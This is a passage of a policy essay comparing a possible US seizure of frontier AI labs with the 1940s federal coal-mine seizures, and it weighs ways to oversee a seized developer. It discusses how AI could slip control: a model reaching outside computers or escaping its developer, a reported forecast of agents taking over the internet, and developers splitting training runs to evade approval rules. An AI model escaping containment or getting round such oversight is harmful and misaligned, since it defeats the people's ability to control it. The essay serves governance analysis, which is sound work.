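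Officials would have far fewer workplaces to watch than they did in the coal seizures. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, an engineer who worked for several years at a frontier developer, counts only three or four private organizations able to produce the most advanced models. A hundred officials would have had to watch 25 mines each in 1946, but the same number would be enough to station at least 25 at each of these organizations.

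Much of a developer's computing, however, takes place in other companies' data centers, so seizing the developer would not necessarily give the government the machines. Those companies would give officials a second source of information. Amazon supplies computing to Anthropic, and its cloud business reportedly alerted officials to the flaw behind the June order. A cloud company could also cut off a training run, the long computation that produces a model, if the developer's managers refused to stop it.

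The 25 officials might not understand what they were watching. Staff at AI developers often can't explain why one experiment succeeded and another failed, jhallard writes, and the things that matter most, such as how quickly a team turns research into a better model, are hard to observe from outside. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, told AI executives, "I don't see what you see in the lab," as quoted in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Officials can more easily see test scores, completed checklists and audit records. Krug's naval officers didn't know mining either, but the Bureau of Mines had inspectors who could measure the air and the dust against a written standard. An AI administration would have fewer experts to borrow and less agreement about what to measure.

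The harm could also spread further. The Centralia explosion was confined to the mine, and closing a mine in time removes the danger. Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and enough computing power can run their own copy. If someone copied the weights, or if the model gained control of outside computers, closing the developer would come too late. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. His forecast may be badly wrong, but if he is even partly right, officials would need to stop dangerous work before anything had visibly gone wrong.

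The managers of a seized AI company would have a lot at stake in getting it back in good order. Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, and has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel. The opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, in Common Dreams, calls these commitments a powerful incentive against any pause. If the payments it cannot cancel were spread evenly over ten years, which they probably aren't, Anthropic would owe about $800 million a week whether or not it was training anything.

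Under Ickes's regulations, the company would keep paying that bill. But it could reserve a claim for damage caused by a specific federal order, such as an order to stop training. The courts awarded Pewee a few thousand dollars for the cost of federal directives. A developer whose computers stood idle for six weeks might claim several billion, so officials would have a financial reason to hesitate before giving such an order, which Krug never had.

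### Keeping the present managers

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalization, a separate government project and a public-private partnership as ways for the US government to centralize AI development. It treats how to manage centralized development as an open question and suggests reviewing past nationalizations for answers. The coal seizures suggest leaving the company's executives in charge and giving them general instructions, which is the simplest answer.

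The best argument for this is that the government can't seize what the staff know. jhallard imagines officials forcing a developer to retrain a model without certain refusals. The staff do it, but take twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave, the company has to reorganize around the gaps, and investors begin to worry that the government will take more. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its competitors. This is a thought experiment, but some evidence supports its main premise. Meta hired leading researchers away from other developers for tens of millions of dollars and, when jhallard wrote, had still not caught up.

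Staff could leave an AI company more easily than most miners could leave a mining town. Even the War Labor Disputes Act did not punish a miner who simply stopped work. A government that replaced an AI company's executives could not make its researchers stay or work as hard as before.

The Cairo Review expects American policy to end up close to this arrangement, with private companies that depend on government contracts, hold security clearances, report on their work and give the government priority in a crisis. That forecast is little help in judging whether the arrangement would be safe. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes central control of AI altogether. If the government seized a developer anyway, someone with his views would presumably want officials to interfere as little as possible.

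Ickes's general instructions worked for coal production because the managers shared his aim. Similar instructions would probably work at an AI company if the government only wanted it to keep serving its customers. But a federal title won't change the mind of a manager who believes a training run is safe. Coal dust remained in the Centralia mine even though the company's president held such a title.

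The argument from staff knowledge may also weaken over time. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and jhallard concedes that success would shift power from hundreds of researchers to perhaps 15 executives. The government could then replace those executives without losing the knowledge that made the company worth seizing.

### Replacing them

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that the country can't leave it in the hands of oligarchs. If the owners' interests are the danger, keeping the executives they chose makes little sense. An executive who holds shares in the company and expects to run it again once the seizure ends has reason to protect its lead over competitors, even when officials want it to slow down.

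A 2025 paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a less abrupt route than seizure. The United States and its allies would set up a public-private partnership to develop frontier AI and might eventually bring the private developers fully into it. According to the paper, the partnership would offer better protection against spies, higher safety standards and more public legitimacy than private companies can. The drawbacks it lists are that the partnership would be more bureaucratic, would reduce perhaps four projects to one, and might impose a single approach where competition would have produced several.

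Officials might not need to take over the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that the government could direct scarce computing power to its own project, leaving private developers unable to train the largest models. The companies would keep their managers, but those managers would have little frontier development left to oversee.

Either way, the new project would need people to run it. The Navy lost money running even Fox's small mine, where the methods were well known. Replacement managers at an AI company would face much larger and less familiar problems. Clayton, who leads the administration's work on AI, has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

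How much this matters depends on what the government wants. An official needs little expertise to keep a training run switched off, but much more to protect the weights, keep existing customers supplied and decide when training could safely resume. Replacement therefore looks most practical for a short shutdown and least practical for the long period of research that supporters of a national project have in mind.

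Replacing the chief executive would also remove a possible check on the government. A chief executive who keeps his post can object to an order, publicly or in court, as Anthropic did in 2026. Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. If the chief executive owed his job to that president, the company's leaders would be unlikely to dispute this view.

### Reserving particular decisions

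The remaining option is to keep the managers but require federal approval for certain decisions, such as starting a large training run, releasing a model or giving anyone access to its weights. Officials would also control emergency stops. The Cairo Review argues that debates about nationalization are really about such decisions and that formal ownership matters less.

Developers have made several similar proposals for companies that the government has not seized. Amodei's November proposal also included a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. On the day he published it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to humans. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture," Ya Libnan reported, because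 large companies could afford the rules and startups could not. His objection has some force against an industry-wide law but little against conditions on a single seized company.

The coal record is encouraging on wages but worrying on safety. Ickes and Krug reserved wage decisions to themselves and kept control of them. Managers could not offer the union a raise, so wages stayed the same until officials acted. Krug also had the final word on safety, but managers could carry on as before unless he stepped in. For eight months he mostly didn't, and coal dust remained in the tunnels. The difference seems to lie in what managers could do when officials did nothing.

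Under Ickes's ten-day rule on extraordinary payments, a manager could not spend the money until the Administrator said he had no objection. The table applies the same principle to an AI company, but this is an inference from the coal rules, and nobody has tested it.

| Decision | What the company does | What happens if officials do not act | Nearest coal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Gives notice and explains its safety measures | The run does not start | Ten days' notice of a major extraordinary payment |
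| Releasing a model, or using it to build the next one | Submits test results | The model stays out of use | Federal approval of wage changes |
| Giving a new person or company access to the weights | Names the recipient and the reason | Nobody new gets access | No close equivalent |
| Stopping dangerous work | Halts at once when an inspector orders it | The work stays stopped | The miners' safety committee's power to withdraw men |

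A developer could try to get around such a list by splitting one large run into several small ones, or by improving a model in ways the list didn't cover. Krug had a similar problem with wages, because managers still chose each miner's job classification. Officials would have to revise the list as the work changed, and they would need the company's own engineers to tell them when it had changed.

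The rule on weights would need particular care. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Restricting only new access, as in the table, would let existing staff keep working while officials decided whether anyone should lose access.

Reserved decisions would also be only as cautious as the officials who made them. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." An administrator who believed that would probably approve most training runs, just as Krug's need for coal made him slow to close dusty mines. If the government seized a company to get ahead of China, reserving decisions to officials might make the company less careful than it would have been under its own managers.

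Even so, this design is better than the other two for a seizure meant to slow or change the work. It leaves the technical work to people who understand it and doesn't rely on them to stop voluntarily. If the seizure is meant only to keep an existing service going, the coal arrangement of general supervision plus the emergency stop would probably be enough.

### A training run that breaks a safety condition

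Suppose officials have seized a developer and kept its chief executive as operating manager. They allow a large training run on condition that the model cannot reach the internet. On the tenth day, an inspector finds a connection through which the model could send requests to outside computers. The records show no harmful use of it so far.

Under the coal code's ordinary procedure, the inspector would tell the chief executive about the violation and recommend closing the connection. If the company closed it that afternoon, the matter would end there, as it probably would for most violations at a well-run company. But the chief executive might answer that the model needs the connection for a test, that his staff are monitoring it, and that closing it would set the run back by a week.

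The inspector's report would then go through the head of his agency to the Administrator, who could investigate and hold hearings before deciding. Neither official would have a deadline, and work would continue meanwhile. If the delay were like the one at Centralia, which lasted at least four months, the company might well finish the training run and begin using the model before anyone ruled on the connection.

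The urgent procedure would need little more than two telephone calls and might take an hour. Carrying out the order should also be quick. Anthropic took only hours to withdraw its models in June, and pausing a training run is simpler, because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one.

The inspector could use the urgent procedure only if he was willing to call the danger imminent. At Centralia, the inspector described the coal dust only as a violation. An honest inspector at a seized AI developer could easily do the same with an unused connection, which is much like undisturbed coal dust.

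Anthropic used a similar test in a bill it drafted for Congress. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could request a halt, and only federal judges in Washington could order one. An open connection with no sign of misuse would probably not meet that standard. The bill concerns private companies, which need more protection from the government than one the government has already seized, so a seizure order could reasonably set a lower threshold.

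A better rule would stop the run as soon as the inspector found a written condition broken, and leave judging the danger until afterward. Developers can evidently survive interruptions. Amodei disclosed in November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI also paused some of its training in 2026. Anthropic chose its delay, so the example doesn't show how quickly an official could act. But if Anthropic could put off an entire training run for six weeks, a stop of a few days to inspect one connection would be a modest burden.

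The company would still need protection from a careless or hostile inspector. In the June dispute, the government said someone had shown how to turn Fable 5 into something like a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. Rozenshtein criticized the order for having no stated standard, and Amodei had asked days earlier for safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

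One answer would be to require the inspector to cite the condition he thought the company had broken, and to give the Administrator three days to confirm or lift the stop. If the Administrator missed the deadline, the run would stay stopped, but the government would start paying the company's losses. Three days is arbitrary, but the coal code was wrong to set no deadline and let the miners bear the risk while officials decided.

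### Outside evaluators as inspectors

A seized developer might already have something like inspectors on site. Amodei wrote in his September essay that AI companies should embed outside evaluators to report incidents and track safety practices. He committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for others, and OpenAI pledged to match it.

Embedded evaluators would have one large advantage over the coal inspectors: they would see the work every day and could notice a new connection soon after someone opened it. The inspectors would have needed nearly a year to visit every seized mine once. In other respects, the evaluators would be in a similar position to Bureau of Mines staff before 1941, who needed the owner's consent to enter. A company that invites evaluators in can presumably also limit what they see or ask them to leave, and a pledge to let them report does not oblige the company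 to stop anything.

A seizure could correct both weaknesses. The government could order the company to give evaluators full access and could let them halt a run that broke a written condition. The government should probably pay the evaluators as well. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers might pay the evaluators' salaries, which Truthout called a conflict of interest. The coal companies paid for almost everything in the seized mines, but the inspectors worked for the Bureau of Mines.

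The company's own employees could also help. Many at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones. Officials could give employees a power like that of the miners' safety committees. But it would be unwise to depend on employees alone, because the committees did not save the men at Centralia, and many AI researchers own shares in their companies and would lose money if a stop lowered the share price.

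Many coal committees were reluctant to certify their mines as safe. Officials running a seized AI developer could avoid this problem by letting employees trigger a temporary stop and keeping the decision to resume for themselves.

Those officials do not yet exist. The Super Intelligence Force coordinates and advises, and none of its announced duties resembles the Coal Mines Administrator's duty to act on an inspector's report. For evaluators to serve as inspectors, a seizure order would have to designate someone to receive their reports and set a deadline for answering them.
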